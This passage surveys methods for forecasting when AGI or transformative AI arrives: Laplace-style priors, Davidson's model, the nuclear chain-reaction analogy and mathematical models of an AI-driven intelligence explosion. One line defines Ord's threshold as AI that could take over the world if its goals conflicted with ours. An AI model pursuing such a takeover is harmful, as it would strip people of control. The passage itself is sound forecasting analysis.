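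Yudkowsky thought a few people might see AGI coming a year or two ahead, but that others would not know whom to believe. He also predicted that sceptics would still be complaining shortly before AGI arrived that no AI could hold a sensible conversation. AI systems now converse fluently, and forecasters still disagree by decades. This disagreement fits his prediction, but forecasters could disagree just as much if AGI were decades away.

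### What today's systems may lack

Some researchers think that large language models, which are trained mainly on text and dominate current AI, are missing an idea. Steven Byrnes, who studies what brain science implies for AI safety, argues in *Foom & Doom* (2025) that the missing idea is a fairly simple learning algorithm, like the one he thinks the human cortex uses. Language models acquire much of their ability by imitating human writing, whereas people developed science and industry with nobody to imitate.

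An algorithm that learns without imitation has to become quite capable before it is useful. Byrnes therefore expects that it will take very little research to get from a version that seems irrelevant to one that far outperforms people. His argument supports a short interval between the discovery and the threshold, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely someone is to make the discovery in a given year.

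Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, still argued in 2026 that language models do not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks AI also needs lasting memory, the ability to plan and a "world model" that learns from video and other sensory data to predict the results of actions. Unlike Yudkowsky and Byrnes, he does not expect human-level AI to arrive suddenly. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it would not be an event and would take at least a decade. So someone can believe that an idea is missing and still expect AI to approach the threshold gradually, because the first systems to use the idea may be weak.

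### The nuclear chain reaction

Nuclear energy crossed a threshold that nobody could date at first but that physicists later predicted to within days. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing particles at them, which took far more energy than it released. That autumn Leo Szilard realised that a reaction could sustain itself if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, but he did not know whether such an element existed.

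Uranium turned out to be suitable for a chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium atoms in 1934 but thought they had made heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence of fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it within weeks. The discovery could therefore have come four years earlier, and nobody could have worked out its date from the energy yields of previous experiments. Even in 1939, Fermi initially put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10%. That spring, several groups showed that fission releases extra neutrons.

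Physicists could now measure how close they were. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, a steady source of neutrons produces a steady level in the pile, which exceeds the source's own output by a factor of

M = 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The sum is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. When k reaches 1, the sum no longer has a limit, and the reaction can sustain itself. Over 10,000 generations, a single burst of neutrons shrinks by a factor of 22,000 if k is 0.999 and grows by a factor of 22,000 if k is 1.001.

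In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used these last two values of k to argue that a tiny change can transform the outcome. They discussed the gradualist expectation that a slightly worse system will precede any powerful one. Yudkowsky granted that an almost critical pile had preceded the first critical one, but said it had existed only an hour earlier.

However, k itself rose gradually, and Fermi's team tracked it. In 1941 they estimated that a lattice of uranium and graphite would have a k of only about 0.87, even if it were infinitely large. By the summer of 1942, purer materials had raised this figure above 1, so a large enough pile could sustain a chain reaction. In mid-November, workers began building one in a squash court at the University of Chicago.

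As the pile grew, the physicists measured its neutrons and plotted a quantity closely related to 1/M. Since 1/M equals 1 − k, it falls to zero at the critical size. For example, if 1/M were 0.4 after 33 layers and 0.2 after 45, a straight line through those points would reach zero at layer 57. Fermi's actual measurements showed that the pile would become critical between the 56th and 57th layers. The team finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December, with neutron-absorbing rods in place. They withdrew the rods the next afternoon, and the reaction sustained itself with a k of about 1.0006.

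How well anyone could forecast this threshold therefore depended on when they tried. In 1933 the date depended on a discovery that might never be made. After 1939 it depended mainly on money and pure materials, and by late November 1942 on how fast people could stack graphite. Outsiders could not make the later forecasts, because physicists had stopped publishing their work on fission. Most people first learned of atomic weapons from the news of Hiroshima.

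Progress can remain hard to predict even after the key insight. A commenter on the discussion between Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the theory of nuclear energy came before the technology, while the theory of steam power came after it. Thomas Savery invented his steam engine in 1698, 126 years before Sadi Carnot worked out the theoretical limit on such engines. Fermi knew that his pile would sustain a chain reaction once k, the neutron multiplication factor, reached 1. AI forecasters can measure a time horizon or a coding uplift, but they don't know what value either must reach. In that respect, AI is closer to early steam power than to the Chicago pile, even if researchers already have every insight they need.

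### What the view predicts

The chain reaction shows that a discovery can make forecasts based on earlier trends wrong, but not how often such discoveries occur. Another commenter imagined a physicist in 1870 who believes that the Earth is too old for gravitational collapse to have powered the Sun all that time. The physicist can infer that a far stronger source of energy exists, but not when people will learn to use it. Similarly, the human brain is evidence that a mechanism for general intelligence exists. AI may reach the threshold by a different mechanism from the brain's, just as the first atomic bombs used fission while the Sun runs on fusion.

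Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for predictions that events could test before AGI arrived. For example, they discussed Codex, a coding system that OpenAI released in 2021. Christiano guessed that it would earn less than $10 million a year at first and that its revenue would then double annually, which gives less than $320 million after five years. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. Christiano's guess was specific enough to test, and it was much too low for the technology as a whole, since AI coding tools now earn far more than $320 million a year.

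A forecaster who allows for so many outcomes scores worse when progress is steady. Suppose a gradualist gives steady progress in some technology an 80% chance each year, and someone who expects jumps gives it 50%. Ten steady years then favour the gradualist by a factor of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110. The other forecaster can avoid this by also saying 80%. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky did something like this for batteries and solar panels, since Yudkowsky wasn't surprised each year by their steady progress. If so, the record of ordinary technologies doesn't help decide between the two views, and the argument depends on why AGI should be different.

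Yudkowsky must also explain why the steady gains of large models don't lead to AGI. In 2021 he thought that gradient descent, the standard method of training a network by repeatedly adjusting it to reduce its errors, memorised relatively shallow patterns very quickly. With enough data, such patterns could cover many tasks without producing the deeper generality that people have, so scores could rise without AGI getting much nearer. He said he would be only mildly surprised if AI had become a big deal ten years later and AGI still hadn't arrived. Byrnes similarly thinks that imitation can take a system a long way without giving it the ability to work out a new field for itself.

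If they are right, models should struggle where they have neither examples to copy nor answers they can check. METR's finding that none of the evaluations designed by AI models was useful fits this prediction. Its estimate that AI is already greatly accelerating Anthropic's progress fits less well, because it suggests that current methods can contribute a lot to research. Even if those methods can't produce AGI, they might help researchers find the missing idea sooner, in which case the date of the discovery would depend partly on the steady trend.

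Dalrymple guessed that Yudkowsky thinks both the diffusion and the jumps matter, and Yudkowsky's view of the economy fits this. He expects world economic output to stay near its trend until AGI arrives, because output combines so many products and bottlenecks that one invention barely moves it. He thinks AGI would break the trend by bypassing the rest of the economy.

Cotra thought Yudkowsky might not even expect AI technology itself to be much jumpier than Christiano does. In the discussion by Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years for AI to go from below human level to above it, while Christiano thought two years likely and ruled out two hours. Much of their disagreement is about how much the world will already have changed by then because of weaker systems.

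A model with both trends and jumps can be correct, but it is hard to refute because its holder can attribute every smooth year to the trend and every break to a jump. Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about gradualism, which he compared to a theory that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, where one step in identifying a Heady occasion is checking how the coin landed. To avoid this problem, a forecaster has to say in advance which quantities will follow their trends, which can jump and how often. Yudkowsky says economic output will follow its trend and AGI can arrive by a jump, but he gives no rate for the jump.

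## The view that arrival should be treated as an event of unknown rate

Yudkowsky gives no rate for the jump he expects, and n years without such a jump give only an upper bound on the rate, about 3/n a year. A forecaster can still assign probabilities to the possible rates and update them after each year without AGI.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset. The probability of a sunrise tomorrow is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession, and the probability of no sunrise is 1/(N + 2).

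If AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and every year since then counts as a failed trial, the 70 failures give transformative AI a 1/72 chance of arriving in the next year and a 12% chance of arriving in the next ten.

The rule's weakness is clearest before any trials have taken place, when it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The post *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* shows that the same reasoning in 2003 would have given the Gherkin, then a new London skyscraper, a 50% chance of collapsing within a year. The rule leaves out what people know beforehand, which is that buildings rarely collapse and ambitious research rarely succeeds at once. Its forecasts therefore start too high and take many years of failure to come down.

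### Davidson's model

Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, reintroduces some of that knowledge. Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In his method, the forecaster chooses what counts as a trial, when the trials began and how likely the first one was to succeed.

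Suppose this first-trial probability is 1/m. In the simplest version, the initial belief about the unknown chance p has a density proportional to (1 − p)^(m−2), which is Laplace's flat distribution when m is 2. Each failure multiplies the density by another factor of (1 − p) and so shifts belief towards lower values. After n failures,

P(next trial succeeds) = 1/(m + n)

With m = 300 and n = 70, the next trial has a 1 in 370 chance of success. The probability that the next ten all fail is

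(369/370) × (370/371) × … × (378/379) = 369/379

or 97.4%, which leaves a 2.6% chance of at least one success. The table repeats the calculation for other first-trial probabilities, with one trial a year.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years | Ten-year chance at the start | Ten-year chance after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 91% | 12% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 17% | 7.8% |
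| 1/100 | 50% | 9.2% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI would greatly change Laplace's forecast, but they hardly affect the forecast of someone who always expected AGI to be difficult. Davidson concludes that this failure is weak evidence against AGI in the near future. Anyone whose probability of AGI by 2036 was much below 5% must have expected from the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, or must be relying on evidence outside the model.

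The forecaster can also decide how firmly to hold the initial belief. Davidson measures this in "virtual successes", v, and replaces n in the formula with n/v. If the first-trial probability is 1/100, then 50 failures reduce it to 1/150 when v is 1, to 1/105 when v is 10 and to 1/600 when v is 0.1. He finds the reduction too small when v is 10 and too large when v is 0.1, so he prefers values between 0.5 and 1.

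The start date matters less than it seems to. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, Davidson gets a 4.2% chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 if trials began in 1956, and 4.8% if they began in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thinks a brain uses. Someone could argue for starting in 5000 BC, because people have tried to automate their work since then, and the chance is still 3.1% when Davidson weights each year by its technological progress. Technology advanced so slowly for most of that time that the years before 1956 amount to only 139 modern ones. If every year counted equally, the chance would be 0.22%.

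### An infinite mean without a chance of "never"

The probability that the first k trials all fail is (m − 1)/(m − 1 + k). With m = 300, it is 50% after 299 years, 9% after 3,000 and 1% after 30,000. The mean wait equals the area under this survival function, which is infinite because the probability falls so slowly. At long horizons, making the horizon ten times longer adds about 690 years to the area.

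In the coin-toss example, the mean became infinite because some paths stalled permanently. Here every path eventually succeeds, and the mean is infinite only because p is uncertain. For any fixed p the mean wait is 1/p years, which is finite, but enough of the probability lies on values of p near zero that the average of 1/p over its possible values is infinite.

The same uncertainty pushes the median date later. If the rate were known, the median remaining wait would stay the same after every failure. In Davidson's model, this wait grows by a year for each year that passes, from 299 years in 1956 to 369 after 70 failures, so the median date has moved 140 years later.

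### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any other input, and Davidson estimates it from four groups of comparable cases, or reference classes. The group he considers most informative is ambitious technologies that an established scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 that were achieved, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list contains only successes, he conservatively gives AGI a 25% chance within 100 years of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. A more optimistic reading gives 1/50.

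Two other groups of technologies give upper limits on the first-trial probability. The first is the transformative technologies that researchers are now pursuing. If there are ten, a high first-trial probability for each would imply that several will arrive soon, but Davidson expects fewer than one every twenty years, which suggests a limit of about 1/100. The second is the technologies that have transformed work and society, which have been rare. Davidson assumes that there have been two, weights the years by technological progress and gets a limit of 1/130.

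The last group is notable mathematical conjectures, of which mathematicians resolve about 1 in 170 a year. This group has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least informative, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 with a central value of 1/300, and calls all the arguments fairly weak. The forecast depends on whether one prefers closer comparisons with poor data or more doubtful ones with good data, much as in the dispute over which wars to count.

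### Counting research or computing instead of years

A year with ten thousand AI researchers probably offers more chances of success than a year with fifty. In another version of the model, each trial is therefore a 1% increase in the total AI research ever done. Davidson uses percentages because he is unsure of even the order of magnitude of the research required.

He sets the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for US research since 1930, gets the same forecast as before. AI research has grown at about 11%, so each calendar year now counts as roughly 2.6 ordinary years. The 64 years to 2020 become 164 failures, the next 16 years become 41 trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is

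41/(299 + 164 + 41) ≈ 8%

Faster growth in the field increases the number of past failures as well as future trials, so it raises the chance of arrival by 2036 only up to a point. If growth is steady, that chance cannot exceed 20% however fast the field grows, because only 16 of the 80 years from 1956 to 2036 were still to come in 2020.

The figures are higher when a trial is defined as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to train an AI system. Davidson expected this amount to rise rapidly as chips became cheaper and companies spent more. The largest training run he knew of had cost about $4.6 million. He put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 11% if spending on one run reached $100 million by then, and at 20% if it reached $100 billion. He also gives half the weight to a recent start date, when training runs first used about as much computation as a human brain does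 in two weeks. This raises the figures because few trials have failed since then.

| What counts as a trial | Central chance of AGI by 2036 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5% to 9% |
| 1% more research in total | 8% | 2% to 15% |
| 1% more computation in the largest training run | 15% | 2% to 25% |

Davidson combines the three versions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. He then shifts weight away from versions that made AGI by 2020 likely. He estimates an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, puts the chance at about 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100, so the median date falls after this century.

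If the model allows for AGI being impossible, assuming a higher chance of success on the first trial can lower the forecast. With a 20% initial weight on impossibility and one trial a year, raising the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/10 lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 6.3% to 5.9%, because 64 years of failure make impossibility much more likely if AGI should have been easy.

### A rule that doesn't depend on the unit of time

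Laplace's rule has another defect, which Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate with two seismologists. Both have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake, and both want the chance of another ten quiet years. One treats the decade as a single failed trial and gets 2/3. The other counts ten failed years and gets

(11/12) × (12/13) × … × (20/21) = 11/21

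or 52%. Dividing the record into N parts gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the parts get smaller. The seismologists disagree because a flat distribution means something different for each unit of time. Before any observations, the first thought a quiet decade had a probability of 1/2, and the second thought it had a probability of 1/11.

Sevilla and Erdil therefore replace the trials with a Poisson process of unknown rate λ and look for an initial belief that stays the same when the unit changes from years to days. It has to be proportional to 1/λ. After S events in T years, the probability of no event in the next t years is then

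(1 + t/T)^(−S)

This formula fails when S is zero because it makes another quiet period of any length certain. The initial belief gives so much weight to tiny rates that a record without events cannot rule them out. Sevilla and Erdil add one virtual event, which changes the probability to (1 + t/T)^(−1). Laplace's rule approaches the same formula as the trials become shorter. For the seismologists' question, that formula gives exactly one half.

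The choice of rule matters less as events accumulate. Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have no earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. With data from only the last three such earthquakes, their method gave 38% and Laplace's rule with monthly trials gave 24%. With data from 14 earthquakes since 1906, their method gave 44% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gave 40%.

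AGI has never arrived, so there are no past events to count. After seventy years without it, the new rule gives a 12.5% chance that it arrives in the next ten, almost the same as Laplace's rule with yearly trials. The new rule no longer depends on the unit of time, but it keeps most of the excessive optimism, and Sevilla and Erdil warn against relying on it where there is good reason to expect a long wait.

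Davidson's approach deals with both problems. A forecaster who chooses the chance of success over the first 20 years, for instance, can divide them into months or years and get nearly the same forecast. His result for m = 300 and n = 70 also has the form of the new rule:

369/379 = (1 + 10/369)^(−1)

The 2.6% is what Sevilla and Erdil's rule would give after 369 years without AGI. Of those years, 70 are real and 299 represent what the forecaster believed in 1956, so about four fifths of the record is judgement. Sevilla and Erdil consider Davidson's approach a solid choice when suitable reference classes exist, though they would like a more rigorous argument for his number of virtual successes.

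### Several breakthroughs of unknown difficulty

In the basic model with yearly trials, AGI was more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later one. A commenter on *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* objected that the chance should rise as technology improves.

The yearly chance of AGI does rise for a time if AGI requires several separate achievements. In the versions Davidson tried, each achievement has its own unknown difficulty, and the yearly chance of completing them all starts very low, climbs for some decades and then slowly declines. When he raised the number of achievements from one to 100, while keeping the chance of AGI in the first 100 years at about 25%, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose only from 4.2% to 6.9%. The effect is small because the forecaster knows only that something is still missing, and it could be the last thing needed.

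Caleb Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) uses a related model to study how the prospect of transformative AI affects saving and interest rates. In the model, a breakthrough may occur each month, and transformative AI arrives after the nth breakthrough. Both n and the monthly chance of a breakthrough are uncertain. Maresca fits the model to existing forecasts, so its dates are not independent evidence of when transformative AI will arrive. He also counts any arrival after 60 years as "never", which makes the calculation easier but removes the distribution's long tail.

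His households learn passively. They notice only that another year has passed without transformative AI, and they shift that year's probability to the remaining dates. He suggests an extension with active learning, in which households would also count the breakthroughs made so far.

The difference can be large. Suppose transformative AI needs three breakthroughs, at most one can occur each year, and the yearly chance of one is unknown but initially averages 10% (m = 10). After 20 years, a passive learner gives transformative AI a 19% chance of arriving in the next ten. An active learner gives it 1% after seeing no breakthroughs, 16% after one and 60% after two, because each breakthrough leaves fewer to make and suggests a higher yearly chance.

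Active learners have to recognise a breakthrough when they see one and have some idea of how many are left. Yudkowsky doubts that forecasters know even roughly how many remain.

### Visible progress

The main objection to counting failures is that it ignores all other available evidence. In the coin-toss example, a forecaster who only counted failures would ignore the score.

Davidson lists this among the model's weaknesses and grants that, for some people, the excluded evidence is the most important they have. In 2021 he thought that leaving it out made his near-term probabilities too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. The usual objection now is that leaving it out makes them too low. The AI Futures Project's forecasters, who use measures of progress, give much earlier dates than Davidson's model.

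Davidson replies that he wanted a starting point. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since learned only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that AGI hasn't arrived. He asks what that person should believe. Answering doesn't require an estimate of what fraction of the way to AGI researchers have come, which would be hard to defend. Forecasters can then revise the answer using other evidence. This is a good defence of the model as a first step, but it also means that 8% isn't a complete forecast.

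A forecaster can start from the model's estimate and work out how strong the other evidence has to be. To raise the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 50%, the evidence must be about 12 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from 2.6%, it must be 37 times as likely. One candidate is that AI systems reached a 16-hour time horizon by 2026. A gradualist might find this very surprising if AGI were still decades away. Somebody who shares Yudkowsky's earlier view that training mostly finds shallow patterns would be less surprised, and would revise the forecast less.

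The model is most useful to people who think AGI depends on one missing idea and that no benchmark measures how close anyone is to finding it. For them, the years of failed search are a large part of the evidence, and Davidson's method uses those years to estimate the arrival rate that Yudkowsky didn't give. They still have to choose a first-trial probability, but they must state it, so others can challenge it.

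### Plans that suit many dates

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) takes visible progress into account and still recommends a wide distribution. He argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident of a narrow range. Someone who is confident must think it very unlikely that experts with other forecasts, and often other kinds of knowledge, understand the matter better.

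Many of those experts are also individually uncertain. When Ord wrote in March 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. But Kokotajlo gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's threshold is AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

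Ord warns policymakers against picking whichever plausible date suits them, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, since it probably won't until transformative AI is almost here. He wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, when the world would be least ready.

Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may have the opposite problem and neglect projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. If a project takes time t, and is worth V if it finishes before transformative AI arrives and nothing otherwise, its expected value is V·S(t). He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its value. A project that would achieve three times as much as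 a quick alternative is still better unless the chance of finishing too late exceeds two thirds.

Late arrival would also change which plans make sense. By 2035, different companies could be leading, unemployment could be high and China could be making its own advanced chips. Ord therefore favours plans that don't depend on who holds power today, and he advises against public claims that would look discredited if transformative AI took another decade to arrive.

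Someone could accept Ord's distribution and still work mainly on early arrival, because an early transition may be more dangerous, a world that resembles the present is easier to plan for, and much of the work would remain useful if AI came late. But his advice is about the whole portfolio of work, in which some people can prepare for the next two years while others begin projects that take ten years.

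## The view that progress speeds itself up

In Davidson's model, the chance of success can depend on how much research people do, but not on how good AI already is. But once AI systems do much of the research, each improvement in them adds to the research effort behind the next. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion. If he was right, forecasts that extend the current trend predict too late a crossing. The size of the error depends on the strength of this feedback, which several groups tried to measure in 2026.

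### The feedback law

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses an equation from the economics of innovation. Its 22 authors include Davidson as well as researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper concentrates on software because a company can use a better AI for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

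Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of effective research labour, human and automated. The law is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, E^λ/A^β. The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up with extra labour, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, since software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises with A when λ is larger than β. Chan and colleagues write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio.

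Their central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39. Doubling A doubles the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. The greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Growth is therefore 1.31 times as fast after each doubling, and the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the whole infinite series takes

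4.5 × (1 + 0.763 + 0.763² + …) = 4.5/(1 − 0.763) = 19.0 months

If r were 1, every doubling would take 4.5 months and A would never become infinite. If r were below 1, each doubling would take longer than the last.

The sum treats the growth rate as constant during each doubling. To let it rise continuously, write ε for λ − β, so that the law becomes dA/dt = cA^(1+ε) for some constant c. Then A^(−ε) falls at the constant rate εc. It reaches zero, and A becomes infinite, at

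T* = 1/(εg)

where g is the initial growth rate. With ε = 0.39 and g = ln 2/4.5, or 15.4% a month, T* is 16.65 months. It comes before 19.0 months because growth already speeds up during the first doubling, which takes 3.9 months instead of 4.5.

Chan and colleagues calculate that nine doublings, which take about 17 months, would make progress more than ten times as fast as today, so a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. They regard the infinity as the point where the equation breaks down, not as a prediction, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. Physical limits must also eventually push r below 1.

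The values of λ and β are uncertain averages of estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would slow down. Computing power grew rapidly over the same period, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from bigger computers. But most of the estimates omit improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so r could be higher.

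A λ of 1.40 is surprising because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate some of one another's work. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged but double T* to 33 months, so even a precise estimate of r would not give a date. The 17 months also start only when AI does all the research, so a forecaster still has to estimate when that will happen. The AI Futures Model covers that stage with its automated coder.

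### Ideas that arrive at random

The feedback law gives a single date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint from October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues replace the law's smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random, and work out how uncertain the date becomes. Their model is a jump process in which ideas arrive faster as capability grows. When capability is A, the wait for the next idea is exponentially distributed, with a rate proportional to A^ε. Each idea multiplies A by 1 + h, so h = 1 means every idea doubles capability.

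Because the rate grows with A, each idea shortens the next expected wait by the factor

q = (1 + h)^(−ε)

If the expected wait for the first idea is m, the later ones are mq, mq² and so on. Their sum is the mean explosion time, which is finite whenever ε is positive:

mean = m(1 + q + q² + …) = m/(1 − q)

An exponential wait has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and the waits are independent, so their variances add:

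variance = m²(1 + q² + q⁴ + …) = m²/(1 − q²)

The relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which simplifies to √((1 − q)/(1 + q)). For ideas that double capability, m is 4.5 months and q is 0.763. The mean is again 19.0 months and the standard deviation is 7 months, so the relative spread is 37%.

In the table, the initial growth rate stays at 15.4% a month and only the size of the ideas varies. Li and colleagues present these figures as illustrations of the mathematics, not as forecasts.

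| Each idea raises capability by | Mean explosion time (months) | Relative spread | Range of the middle 90% (months) | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An infinitesimal amount (the smooth law) | 16.65 | 0 | exactly 16.65 | 0 |
| 1% | 16.7 | 4% | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 14% | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| A factor of 2 | 19.0 | 37% | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| A factor of 10 | 25.2 | 65% | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

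Larger ideas make both very early and very late dates more likely, as larger jumps do when they arrive at a constant rate. At a constant rate, the uncertainty averages out as the number of jumps grows. When progress speeds itself up, large ideas leave the date uncertain even though infinitely many precede the explosion, because the later waits are too short to offset the first few. The first wait alone accounts for 42% of the variance when ideas double capability, and for 83% when they multiply it by ten. One slow idea at the start is enough to make the explosion late, but an early one requires several quick ideas in a row, so the ranges extend further above the mean than below it.

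The ideas can differ in size. Li and colleagues prove that ideas of equal size give the smallest relative spread for a given mean and initial rate of ideas. If the factor by which an idea multiplies capability instead follows a power law with an exponent of 1.26, about one idea in 18 multiplies it by more than ten. The mean is the same as when every idea doubles capability and the initial rate is the same, but the relative spread rises from 37% to 49%.

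In this model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, regardless of the randomness or the sizes of the ideas.

### Forecasting while it happens

After each idea, the process begins again with every expected wait shortened in the same proportion, so the remaining time, measured in current expected waits, always has the same distribution. With doubling-sized ideas, it averages 4.2 expected doubling times, with a relative spread of 37%. If the next doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, the forecast is 19 months, give or take 7. If it is expected to take half a month, the forecast is about nine weeks, give or take three. Even for someone who knows every parameter and watches every idea, the forecast error shrinks in days as the date approaches but remains the same share of the time left.

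This makes the doubling time a better trigger for preparations than a calendar date. Suppose a government needs 12 months to put a response in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the explosion. With doubling-sized ideas, there is a 5% chance that the remaining time is less than 2.15 expected doubling times, so the government must start while the expected doubling time is at least 12/2.15, or 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, when a government starting its response would already have a 14% chance of not finishing in time.

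These results assume that the forecaster knows ε. If ε might be close to zero, the explosion could take a very long time. In the smooth model, T* exceeds t when ε lies between 0 and 1/(gt), which has probability roughly proportional to 1/t for large t. This makes the mean wait infinite, even if we count only cases where ε is positive and an explosion is certain. The mean was infinite in Davidson's model for much the same reason.

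Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09 and gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If r is above 1, the median explosion time is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. If r were known to be 1.39, with doubling-sized ideas, the chance of waiting more than five years would be about 1 in 7,000. Including the 26% chance that no explosion happens raises the median from 17.3 months to about 27.

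An observer may also want to know whether an explosion has begun or growth is still steadily exponential, with ideas of the same size arriving at a constant rate. During an explosion, the logarithm of the rate rises by ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h) with each idea. Early ideas barely distinguish the two cases, but the evidence grows in proportion to ℓ²n³, where n is the number of ideas. For a 5% chance of error in either direction, the observer needs about 3.19/ℓ^(2/3) ideas when ℓ is small. The table gives exact numbers.

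| Each idea raises capability by | Ideas needed | Average time until the observer can tell (months) | Average time then left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| A factor of 2 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| A factor of 10 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

With small ideas, the observer can detect the acceleration while most of the expected time remains. With doubling-sized ideas, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start by the time the observer can detect it. Even these figures are optimistic, because the observer knows the initial rate and the exact acceleration to look for. Li and colleagues expect that somebody who doesn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many ideas, though they haven't proved it. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily slight, no fixed number of ideas would be enough.

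Real observers also can't count ideas directly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The next day, the maintainers of the collection withdrew three because of a sign error. It is unclear whether an observer should count manuscripts, families or only the results that someone later uses. If we group several ideas into one, Li and colleagues' formulas may no longer hold, because the total of several exponential waits is not exponential.

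### Explosion without a threshold, and a threshold without explosion

A becomes infinite at the explosion time, but transformative AI requires only a finite level of capability. If each idea doubles A, then A reaches 8 times its initial value after 10.6 months on average, 1,024 times after 17.7 months and about a million times after 18.9 months. A therefore crosses a modest threshold long before the explosion. As with superexponential growth in the time horizon, the exact level of a distant threshold hardly affects when it is crossed, provided the law holds up to that level.

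A growth law can fit a long record and then fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow within about a decade of their paper. Similarly, if r falls below 1 before AI reaches the threshold, the crossing could come much later than the feedback law implies.

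An idea can't help with research until a company has trained and deployed a model that uses it, and a training run can take three months or more. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D, so that research labour at time t depends on A at time t − D, while the difficulty of new ideas still depends on the current A. During any period of length D, past values of A determine the available labour, which is finite, so A can rise only by a finite amount. They prove that an explosion is therefore impossible for any r, however short the delay, both for the smooth law and for random ideas.

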